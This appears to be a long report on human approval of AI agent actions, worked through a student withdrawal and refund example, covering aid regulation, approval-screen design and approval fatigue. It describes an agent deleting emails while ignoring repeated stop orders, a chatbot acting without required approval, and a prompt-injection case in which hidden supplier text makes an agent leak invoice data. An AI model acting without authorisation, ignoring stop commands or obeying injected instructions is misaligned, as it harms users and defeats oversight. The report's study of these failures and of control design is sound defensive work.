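### Separating the authorisation and payment of US federal aid

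The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but universities that handle federal grants and loans under Title IV of the Higher Education Act must follow 34 CFR 668.16 (*Standards of administrative capability*, eCFR). The regulation requires a university to separate authorising payments from disbursing them, so that no office is responsible for both functions for the same student. At least two "organizationally independent individuals" who are not members of the same family must carry out the two functions.

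*A School's Financial Management Systems*, guidance from the Department of Education's Federal Student Aid office, applies the separation of authorisation and disbursement to computer systems. It requires that no one person be able to change data that affects both. It also warns that automation can blur the two functions until they happen almost simultaneously. If awards flow automatically from the aid office's system to the business office's, the school has to separate the functions elsewhere, for example by restricting who can change an award and recording who does.

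The withdrawal agent recalculates a student's aid and then issues the refund. When the refund includes federal aid, the regulation divides this work between two independent people. The regulation refers to offices and individuals, not software, so the safest reading is that one person must approve the recalculation and a second, independent person must approve the refund.

If the two reviewers split the 400 cases evenly and each approves every action in her own 200, the same person authorises and releases each student's money. That would appear to break the rule, however carefully she checks. If an aid officer approves the recalculations and someone in the business office approves the refunds, the functions stay separate, but the work takes longer because two people have to understand each case.

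The guidance states that aid staff should not be able to change data entered by the registrar's office. An aid officer who can direct an agent with write access to both offices' records may be able to change that data through the agent. The same concern applies to an administrator who can alter the agent's instructions for both awards and payments.

The regulation also requires an adequate number of qualified staff, and the Department considers the degree of automation, among other factors, when judging whether a university has enough. It doesn't limit how many payments one person may authorise in an hour. Because the regulation requires universities to disburse aid in a timely manner, a long approval queue could also become a compliance problem.

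### Case-by-case judgement by aid administrators

Section 479A of the Higher Education Act (20 U.S.C. 1087tt) authorizes financial aid administrators to adjust the figures used to calculate a student's aid. For example, an administrator may lower the income figure because a parent has lost a job. Administrators call this professional judgment. They must exercise it case by case, based on adequate documentation, which can include an interview with the student. The circumstances must set the student apart from a group. A university may not have a policy of denying all requests.

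The statute does not mention software. An agent could presumably collect the documents and draft a recommendation, but letting it make the adjustment would be hard to reconcile with a law that gives that power to an administrator. A fixed rule that halves the recorded income whenever a parent becomes unemployed would also be doubtful, even if an administrator had approved the rule, because nobody would be judging the individual case.

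*Special Cases*, guidance from the Department's Federal Student Aid office, requires the university to document its reason for approving or denying a request. A log showing that someone clicked "approve" at 10:42 records the decision but not the reason. The student cannot appeal the decision to the Department, so the quality of the administrator's review matters more.

Most withdrawals need no professional judgment, because the usual recalculation follows a federal formula. But the order of the agent's actions can matter. Under the guidance, an aid office cannot use professional judgment for a student who is no longer enrolled. If a student asks to withdraw while a request for professional judgment is pending, and the agent cancels her enrolment first, the office may lose the power to grant the request. A reviewer who checks only the later aid calculation would miss the problem, because the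 arithmetic would be correct. To protect the student, someone has to look for a pending request before approving the cancellation.

### State law on enrolment decisions

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before its main duties took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions in areas that include "education enrollment or opportunity".

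Colorado's new AI law drops the requirement for impact assessments. It focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

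Colorado's "materially influences" test is broader than the GDPR's "solely" test. An admissions reader may consider a score carefully and still be influenced by it, so Colorado's law could cover the software even when a person makes a careful decision. Alston & Bird cautions that it may take rulemaking or litigation to settle what the law covers, because its definitions overlap.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also cover enrolment, with compliance due from 1 January 2027. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is binding and more specific than the wording of the UK Act. However, the underlying privacy law applies to businesses above certain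 thresholds, so it generally excludes public and non-profit universities, though it could cover a large for-profit college.

### The five actions in the withdrawal example

The table applies the data protection and student aid rules to the agent's five actions. An American university would not normally need the middle column, nor a European one the last. The entries are interpretations, since none of these laws mentions an agent that processes withdrawals.

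| Action | EU and UK data protection law | US federal aid rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the enrolment | Probably a significant decision if the agent has to judge what the student wants or when the withdrawal takes effect | May end the chance of professional judgment, so pending requests come first |
| Recalculate the aid | Probably a significant decision | Part of authorising payment; an administrator must decide any special adjustment |
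| Issue the refund | Significant if the amount matters enough to the student | If it includes federal aid, someone independent of the person who authorised it must handle payment |
| Update the student record | Usually clerical, but a withdrawal date can determine the student's rights | Aid staff should not be able to change the registrar's data |
| Email the student | Usually not a decision, but the email can give notice of one | Neither rule requires approval of the message |

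No court in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to have ruled on whether approving an AI agent's proposal makes the result a human decision. A case about a student's withdrawal would also raise the question of which action was the decision. Suppose the agent picks the wrong withdrawal date from a letter and records it without approval, and a reviewer later approves the refund calculated from that date. Even though the arithmetic is correct and the reviewer had full authority to reject the refund, a court could find, by analogy with the SCHUFA judgment, that the agent made the real decision when it chose the date.

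## How an approval step works in software, and what its screen leaves out

An approver can pass a refund calculated from the wrong withdrawal date because nothing on the screen looks odd. Suppose the student in the withdrawal example has paid $5,000 in fees from her own savings for a 100-day term, and the university refunds fees in proportion to the days left. In her letter, she explains that she has been looking after her father since 10 September and asks to withdraw from 3 November, the day she is writing. The agent uses 10 September, day 18 of the term, as the withdrawal date and calculates a refund of 82%, or $4,100. The correct date is 3 November, day 72, which gives a refund of 28%, or $1,400.

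### One refund, from proposal to log

The agent proposes the refund as a structured request with exact values: pay $4,100 to this student, into the bank account ending 3381, for case 1187. The software that runs the agent intercepts the request before it reaches the finance system, saves it and suspends work on the case. The agent can work on other cases in the meantime.

The reviewer then sees a display built from the request and approves, edits or rejects the request. Approving releases the payment as proposed, and editing releases it with a changed value, such as a different amount. But if the reviewer changes $4,100 to $1,400, the student record may still contain the September date, and the agent may already have drafted an email promising $4,100. After an edit, the software should therefore send every linked action back to be recalculated.

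A rejection stops the payment, but the software should also give the agent the reviewer's reason. Otherwise the agent might try to achieve the same result another way, such as by crediting the student's account. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. A refund reviewer likewise needs to be able to choose between rejecting the amount and ruling out any payment on the case, by any route.

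The system must execute exactly what the reviewer approved. Suppose she approves the refund at 10:42 and the finance system sends its payments at 16:00. If her approval covers "the refund for case 1187" in general, the agent could change the amount or the bank account in between, and the software would send a payment with details she never saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes software that binds each approval to the values the reviewer saw, and recommends another check if those values change. The software can do this by computing a short code, or fingerprint, from all the values in the request at approval and again just before payment. If even one digit has changed, the codes differ and the request goes back to the reviewer.

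A fingerprint detects changes to the request, but not to the facts the request was based on. If the library charges the student $300 for lost books at noon, the request still reads $4,100 even though she is now owed less. The software should therefore recheck the balances and dates that the amount depends on. Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, if a network fault makes the software retry the payment, it could send the money twice.

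If nobody decides in time, the refund should stay unpaid. Security engineers call this failing closed, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) lists it among the established principles of permission design. If requests were approved automatically after 48 hours, an office with a long queue would lose its approval step in the weeks when its reviewers are busiest. But a request shouldn't stay in the queue indefinitely either, because the student may need the money. A sensible design would pass the request to a second named reviewer after one working day and alert a manager before any deadline that affects the student. After about a week, it would cancel the proposal so that the agent has to prepare a new one from current data.

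Finally, the software records the proposed values, the decision and its reason, any edits, the reviewer's name, the times and the transaction number from the finance system. The agent should not write this record, because an agent that misread a letter may also misdescribe what it did. The log should include a copy of what the reviewer saw. If the screen showed only a name and an amount, the reviewer could not have spotted the wrong date, and the office needs to fix the screen rather than retrain her.

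### Approval enforced by software or requested in a prompt

An approval step is enforced if the agent cannot act without approval. The simplest way to enforce it is to give only the approval software the password to the finance system, so that no request reaches that system until a person approves it. In an instructed approval step, the agent can issue refunds on its own, and only its prompt tells it to ask first. A reviewer may not notice the difference as long as the agent follows the instruction.

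*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 can ask for approval while they run. Fourteen let users write rules for the agent, often in plain language. The model itself has to interpret and obey plain-language rules, which the paper calls "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

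Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment research at Meta, lost emails this way in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own computer. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Yue says her instruction disappeared in the process.

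OpenClaw then started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. These details and the explanation that compaction was the cause come from Yue's own posts.

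Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). That seems only partly right. A larger test might have exposed the problem, but no test can guarantee that an agent will retain an instruction through every long session. A university could easily have the same problem if it tested an agent on 20 withdrawals in July and then gave it several hundred in the first week of term.

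Her attempts to stop the agent were also messages to the model, so they had the same weakness as her original instruction. An office therefore needs a stop control outside the agent, such as a switch that cuts off its access to the finance system. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, OpenClaw afterwards produced an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, but a later compaction could remove that promise too.

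A setting called "Needs approval" may not enforce approval. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With that setting selected, the Claude chatbot requested approval only some of the time, and in one case it created an email draft without doing so. The technical record marked that request as not requiring approval, and the chatbot's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Users could prevent this behaviour only by blocking the tool completely. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval every time, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without requesting it. A draft does little harm, and the vendors may have changed both products since, but a university should not rely on a setting's name as evidence that the software enforces approval.

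An office can check its system by making a test copy, removing "ask before paying" from the prompt, and telling the agent to issue a refund. If the payment still waits for a person, the software is probably enforcing the step. The office should repeat the test many times with different wording, because Claude's setting would have passed some single tests and failed others.

### Approving actions, plans and batches

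A reviewer who approves actions one at a time sees each action's exact values but little else. The five actions in one withdrawal may reach her hours or days apart, mixed in with other students' cases. She might approve the September date on Monday as a routine record update, and the $4,100 refund on Wednesday without seeing the letter again.

If she approves the whole plan for a case, she can see how the actions depend on one another, and she reads the letter once instead of five times. The two reviewers would make 400 decisions a week instead of 2,000, with five times as long for each. But some of the values may not exist yet. If the plan only lists "recalculate aid, then issue refund", she approves an amount that nobody knows. The agent should therefore calculate every value before it changes anything, then present the complete case. If a value changes while the agent is carrying out the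 plan, the rest of the plan needs a new approval.

When a refund includes US federal aid, a second person has to approve the refund itself, because a rule requires authorisation and payment to be separate. That person should see the same evidence as the first.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested when to place checks within a plan by having 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Participants finished 13.54% faster with checks at selected points than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the selected points. An earlier study by the same team, with eight people, suggests why. After noticing a mistake, participants typically went back through the steps to find its source, corrected it and had the agent redo everything that followed. Checking every step would keep mistakes from spreading, but one participant would rather have done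 the task than do all that checking.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference in tasks that people could redo. A refund can't simply be redone once it has left the university's account, so someone must check it before payment, even if a single check at the end would be quicker. Their result still supports an early check on whatever the later steps depend on, which in a withdrawal is mainly the date. At 45 seconds each, checking 400 withdrawal dates would take five of the reviewers' 60 hours a week.

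In batch approval, the reviewer decides on many similar actions at once, such as 50 refunds in a list. A list makes outliers easy to see, but a $4,100 refund would not stand out among refunds that range from $200 to $6,000. If the withdrawal office divided its 400 weekly cases at random into eight batches of 50, about five batches would contain at least one serious error. A reviewer who could only accept or reject a whole batch would have to delay dozens of correct cases to stop one wrong one, and would soon be reluctant to do so. Batch approval suits actions that are nearly identical and easy to correct, such as reminders from one template. The screen should let the reviewer remove individual items.

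No published study seems to have compared plan approval with batch approval directly. The closest evidence concerns rules that people write in advance, which amount to approving or refusing a whole category of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and they blocked about 40%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

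Most of this gap came from participants' own approvals, not from the automatic permissions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unrequested actions came back to them for a decision. They approved 66.8% of those, compared with 40.3% in the group that had set no rules. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. The comparison is also weaker because, after the initial random assignment, Yan recruited further participants only for the group with rules.

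Even the more careful group let through about four in ten unrequested actions. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, but participants had to compare it with the original request themselves.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Hossain and colleagues studied a harder version of this problem, in which the reviewer cannot tell what is wrong by looking at the proposed action. In their example, an agent reconciles supplier invoices and sends the results to an external auditor. The user has told it to send only summary totals, but it follows hidden instructions in one supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

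The agent is allowed to read invoices, create files and send email. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who checks only this request has no reason to reject it, but approving it sends the auditor the detailed data that the user said to leave out. To notice the problem, the reviewer must know where the file's contents came from and what the user originally asked. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure. The $4,100 refund is similar, though no attacker is involved. The university allows the refund and the arithmetic is correct, but the mistake was made several steps earlier.

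Hossain and colleagues tested what would help by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each participant decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, making 960 decisions in all. The tasks had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some unsafe requests were visibly wrong, for example because the recipient was prohibited, while others were wrong only in light of earlier steps.

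| Display | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values | The description, plus details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The exact values, the user's original instruction and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
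| Summary of consequences | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 39 with the log, and then to 29 with the summary. The log and the summary contained the same facts, so any difference between their results should come from how the facts were arranged. In the invoice case, the summary showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The summary did not label this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare it with the instruction quoted above.

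The summary may be much better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, or slightly worse. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it changed the rate of unsafe approvals by -7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -19.7 to +3.8. They did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. They also do not say whether they assigned people to the displays at random. The study provides fairly good evidence for showing reviewers the history of a case, but weaker evidence for preferring a particular way of summarising it.

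The better displays also had drawbacks. Participants took about twice as long per decision with the summary as with the conventional prompt, and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests instead of 10. These refusal rates would be unworkable in the withdrawal example. At 14.2%, reviewers would send back about 280 of the 1,992 correct actions each week to stop six of the eight wrong ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse far fewer, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. But reviewers who rarely see an error may also miss more of the unsafe requests, especially as their attention falls over many prompts, so an office should not assume that a similar screen would catch 76% of them.

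The summary did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a step-by-step account might work better. Refund errors can involve this kind of chain, starting in a letter and passing through a date and a calculation before reaching the payment.

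Hossain and colleagues generate their summaries with a separate program that records what the agent does and tracks which files it used to make others. In tests on 120 unsafe cases, this program missed seven and flagged another six as lacking enough evidence to judge. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the study does not show how many people would notice a wrong one. If the agent wrote the summary itself, a refund screen might state with confidence that the student left on 10 September, even if that date were wrong.

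### What a refund screen should show

A conventional prompt for the refund might read "Issue refund of $4,100 for case 1187?" with two buttons. The prompt accurately describes the proposed action, but the reviewer cannot tell from it that the amount is wrong. The table shows what a better screen would contain. It draws on the design principles of Hossain and colleagues, which are to quote the user's intent, show the exact action, state its combined effect and link each claim to evidence. It also includes whether the action can be reversed, which Salerno and colleagues recommend making clearer. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on student refunds.

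| Item on the screen | For this refund | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The student's request, in her own words | "Please withdraw me from today, 3 November" | An action she did not ask for, or the wrong date |
| The exact payment | $4,100 to the account ending 3381, unchanged for two years | A wrong amount or a diverted payment |
| The calculation and its inputs | $5,000 × 82%, counting from a withdrawal on 10 September | Correct arithmetic on a wrong input |
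| Records that bear on the inputs | The student submitted coursework on 29 October | A date that conflicts with what she did |
| Missing evidence | The housing office has not confirmed whether she owes rent | A refund that ignores a debt |
| The combined effect | The university keeps $900, and her record shows no attendance after 10 September | Harm beyond the payment itself |
| Reversibility | The payment leaves at 16:00, and after that the university has to ask her to return any excess | A decision that needs more time |

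The screen should show the most important facts together, directly above the buttons: "This pays $4,100 because the agent recorded 10 September as the withdrawal date. In the letter, the student asks to withdraw from 3 November." A reviewer who reads them can find the mistake without redoing the calculation. The software should take the amounts and dates from the university's systems and show the letter itself, not the agent's account of it. It should also leave a visible blank where information is missing, because a reviewer who sees no warning may assume that somebody has checked.

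The screen should show what the agent is allowed to do separately from what the student wanted, as Salerno and colleagues advise. A green tick beside "within refund limit" means only that the agent is allowed to pay this amount. If the tick is the most prominent thing on the screen, a reviewer could easily think it means the amount is correct.

The reviewer needs buttons to approve, edit, reject with a reason, or pass the case to a colleague. There should be no "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues warn that such buttons widen an agent's permissions over time, and Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If an office wants some refunds to go out without approval, whoever is responsible for its approval rules should make that change, not a reviewer rushing to clear a queue.

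## Why reviewers stop reading repeated prompts

A well-designed refund screen helps only if the reviewer reads it, and people read prompts less carefully as they see more of them. This is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Hospital researchers call the result alert fatigue, and security researchers call it approval fatigue when the prompts ask for consent.

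Suppose a new reviewer joins the withdrawal office and intends to read everything. She decides on 200 actions a day, of which one in 250 is seriously wrong. On about 45% of days, she will see no serious errors. After two weeks, she will have checked some 2,000 proposals and learned, correctly, that the next one is almost certainly fine. She can approve it in a second instead of spending a minute or two checking it.

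She also rarely hears about the errors she missed, so skipping a check seems harmless to her even when it isn't. If she approves the $4,100 refund without opening the letter, the money goes out. The student may never query an overpayment, and if an auditor finds it a year later, probably nobody will tell the reviewer. Careful checking takes her time immediately, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the student or the university.

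### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command among routine ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where they were prompted to approve an agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

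Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that judges commands in place of a person, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases, the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so they would have added very little as a second check.

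The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

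Repetition within a session also doesn't explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in other software. Others may not have understood the command, or may have reasoned that nothing they approved in a test environment could hurt anyone. The last explanation makes it hard to apply the 13.6% elsewhere, since a programmer whose own files were at risk would have had more reason to look.

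Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The post does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the experiment, although a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It cautions against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the classifier.

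People did much better in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, stopping roughly half of the bad requests when shown ordinary prompts. But each person made at most 18 decisions, and bad requests were common. The tasks differed too much to prove that these conditions caused the gap, but a short trial with many planted errors could well make an office's reviewers look better than they are.

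### What people do with prompts in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Users may well read a plan more closely than a repeated request to run a command, because a plan sets out the work before it starts, when they probably still have an opinion about how to do it.

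The two rates do not cleanly measure attention, though. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach. Most single commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. The experiment is more informative than the usage figures because it had a known right answer, and most testers got it wrong.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Sixty-two per cent of users had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

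For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as deleted or overwritten work, and the rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision.

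One of their examples is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what that code does. Uninformative prompts probably speed up habituation, because people soon notice that reading them doesn't change their decision. A prompt that reads "Issue refund of $4,100 for case 1187?" would have the same effect on a refund reviewer.

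People may also turn off safeguards that block legitimate work. In one of the reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues cannot calculate from these reports how risky it is to switch prompts off, because people rarely post about an uneventful session or a prompt that stopped a mistake. Mistakes by the language model contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, so users were not the main cause. Zhong and colleagues also use their findings to argue for a file system they built, which requires fewer decisions from users.

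Programmers can usually turn off approval prompts on their own computers, but a reviewer in a student office should not be able to. If she can't keep up, her easiest shortcut is to approve without reading, which doesn't show up in the settings the way a disabled prompt does.

### Medication alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with repeated prompts. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software can check it against information such as the patient's allergies and other medicines, and alert the doctor to possible problems. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and continue. Overriding is the nearest equivalent of pressing "approve".

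Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, recalls that doctors at her Rotterdam hospital complained of useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. Her thesis reprints a 2006 review she co-wrote of 17 publications on the subject. Apart from alerts about serious overdoses, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. At one hospital, the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. In a survey of British general practitioners, 22% admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them.

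Later reviews have found similar results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that 79.8% were overridden (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

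High override rates alone do not show that repetition causes the overrides. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what is relevant. The other was desensitisation, in which a particular alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

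Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders when she received three per visit would accept 14% with four and just under 10% with five. Acceptance also fell by about 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall further.

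Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits a clinician had. They also followed six newly introduced reminders for signs of desensitisation. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, showed an early peak followed by a decline, probably because many patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

This result fits poorly with a simple account of habituation, in which each exposure reduces attention a little more. However, it comes from only six reminders, and clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 a year may have discounted a new one from its first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may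 have differed in other ways, despite adjustments for factors such as how ill their patients were.

On balance, the hospital evidence more strongly supports the explanation that people stop reading prompts because of their number and uselessness than the explanation that they stop simply because time passes. A new colour or layout might help for a while if people have lost interest because a prompt is familiar, but they will soon ignore the new design too if they have correctly learned that the prompt rarely contains useful information.

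### Why many overrides are correct

A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may be careless, or the alerts may be poor. The software might warn about an allergy the patient does not have, or about an interaction between a tablet and a skin cream when too little of the cream enters the blood to matter. It might repeat a warning about two medicines the patient has taken together for years. Sometimes the risk is real but smaller than the risk of leaving the illness untreated, so the doctor prescribes the combination and monitors the patient.

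Independent experts have checked many overrides against patient records and guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Even a technically correct alert may not be a good reason to change the prescription. In a study included in the 2006 review, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts.

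*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. It sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at increased risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The override rate could not have distinguished the two groups, since both consisted entirely of overrides.

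Harm after an override is less common than the override rates might suggest. In three studies that the 2006 review covers, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Such events are not always preventable, because a sick patient can have a bad reaction even when the doctor made the best available choice. Two of the studies also assessed preventability, and found that preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

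Differences in override rates between types of alert are a better clue to inattention. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when people override every type of alert at a similar rate. At one hospital in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 90% of alerts overall, but only 27% of those for serious overdoses. They were evidently still reading enough to recognise some of the important warnings, although the overall rate alone could suggest that they were dismissing alerts indiscriminately.

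Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had specified how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend measuring it as a significant and sustained fall in how often people respond appropriately, compared with an established baseline. By that standard, most published override rates cannot show that fatigue occurred. An override rate can also fall without anyone reading alerts more closely, because removing alerts that nearly everyone overrides lowers the average. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts.

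### From coding and prescribing to a student office

A refund reviewer should have several advantages over Anthropic's testers. She may have handled refunds for years, so she could notice that 82% is an odd refund for a student who submitted coursework last week. Her name is in the log, and she may have to explain a mistake to a colleague or a student. But doctors also have expertise and heavy responsibility, and they have still overridden some alerts that they should have heeded.

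Reviewing is a refund reviewer's main task, at least during the hours set aside for it, so she has less reason to resent a prompt than a doctor or programmer, who usually sees one while trying to do something else. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One doctor in the study said they had opened the chart with "a very specific goal". The refund reviewer still has a queue to finish, though, and approving is the fastest way to finish it.

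Results would probably be worse in an office, mainly because that queue is so long. At 108 seconds per action, each reviewer in the withdrawal example spends an hour and a half on her first 50 decisions and still has 150 to make that day. If she stopped 17% of wrong actions among the first 50 and 5% afterwards, she would catch 8% overall. The office would then stop fewer than one of its eight serious errors a week. Its refund reviews would also cost more than they saved, because under the earlier assumptions they break even at a catch rate of about 11%.

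These percentages come from testers with nothing at stake, and Anthropic did not test whether a lunch break or a night's sleep restores attention. A refund reviewer could therefore do considerably better. But the testers had to spot a clearly dangerous command, while a reviewer has to compare dates to notice that a $4,100 refund is wrong.

Repeated prompts are also likely to be a problem, because the agent asks for five approvals in each case. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who overrode the first reminder for a patient overrode 87.9% of later repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. The five approvals concern different actions, so they are not true repeats, but a reviewer who has approved one action in a case may treat the next as already checked.

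Approval prompts are also less informative than medication alerts, which appear only when the software has found a possible problem. Doctors learned to dismiss those alerts, although experts in two studies from the 2006 review judged only 36.5% and 39% of them to be false positives. By comparison, if the withdrawal office sends every action to a reviewer, 249 of every 250 prompts concern an action with nothing seriously wrong.

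## Why reviewers agree with wrong recommendations

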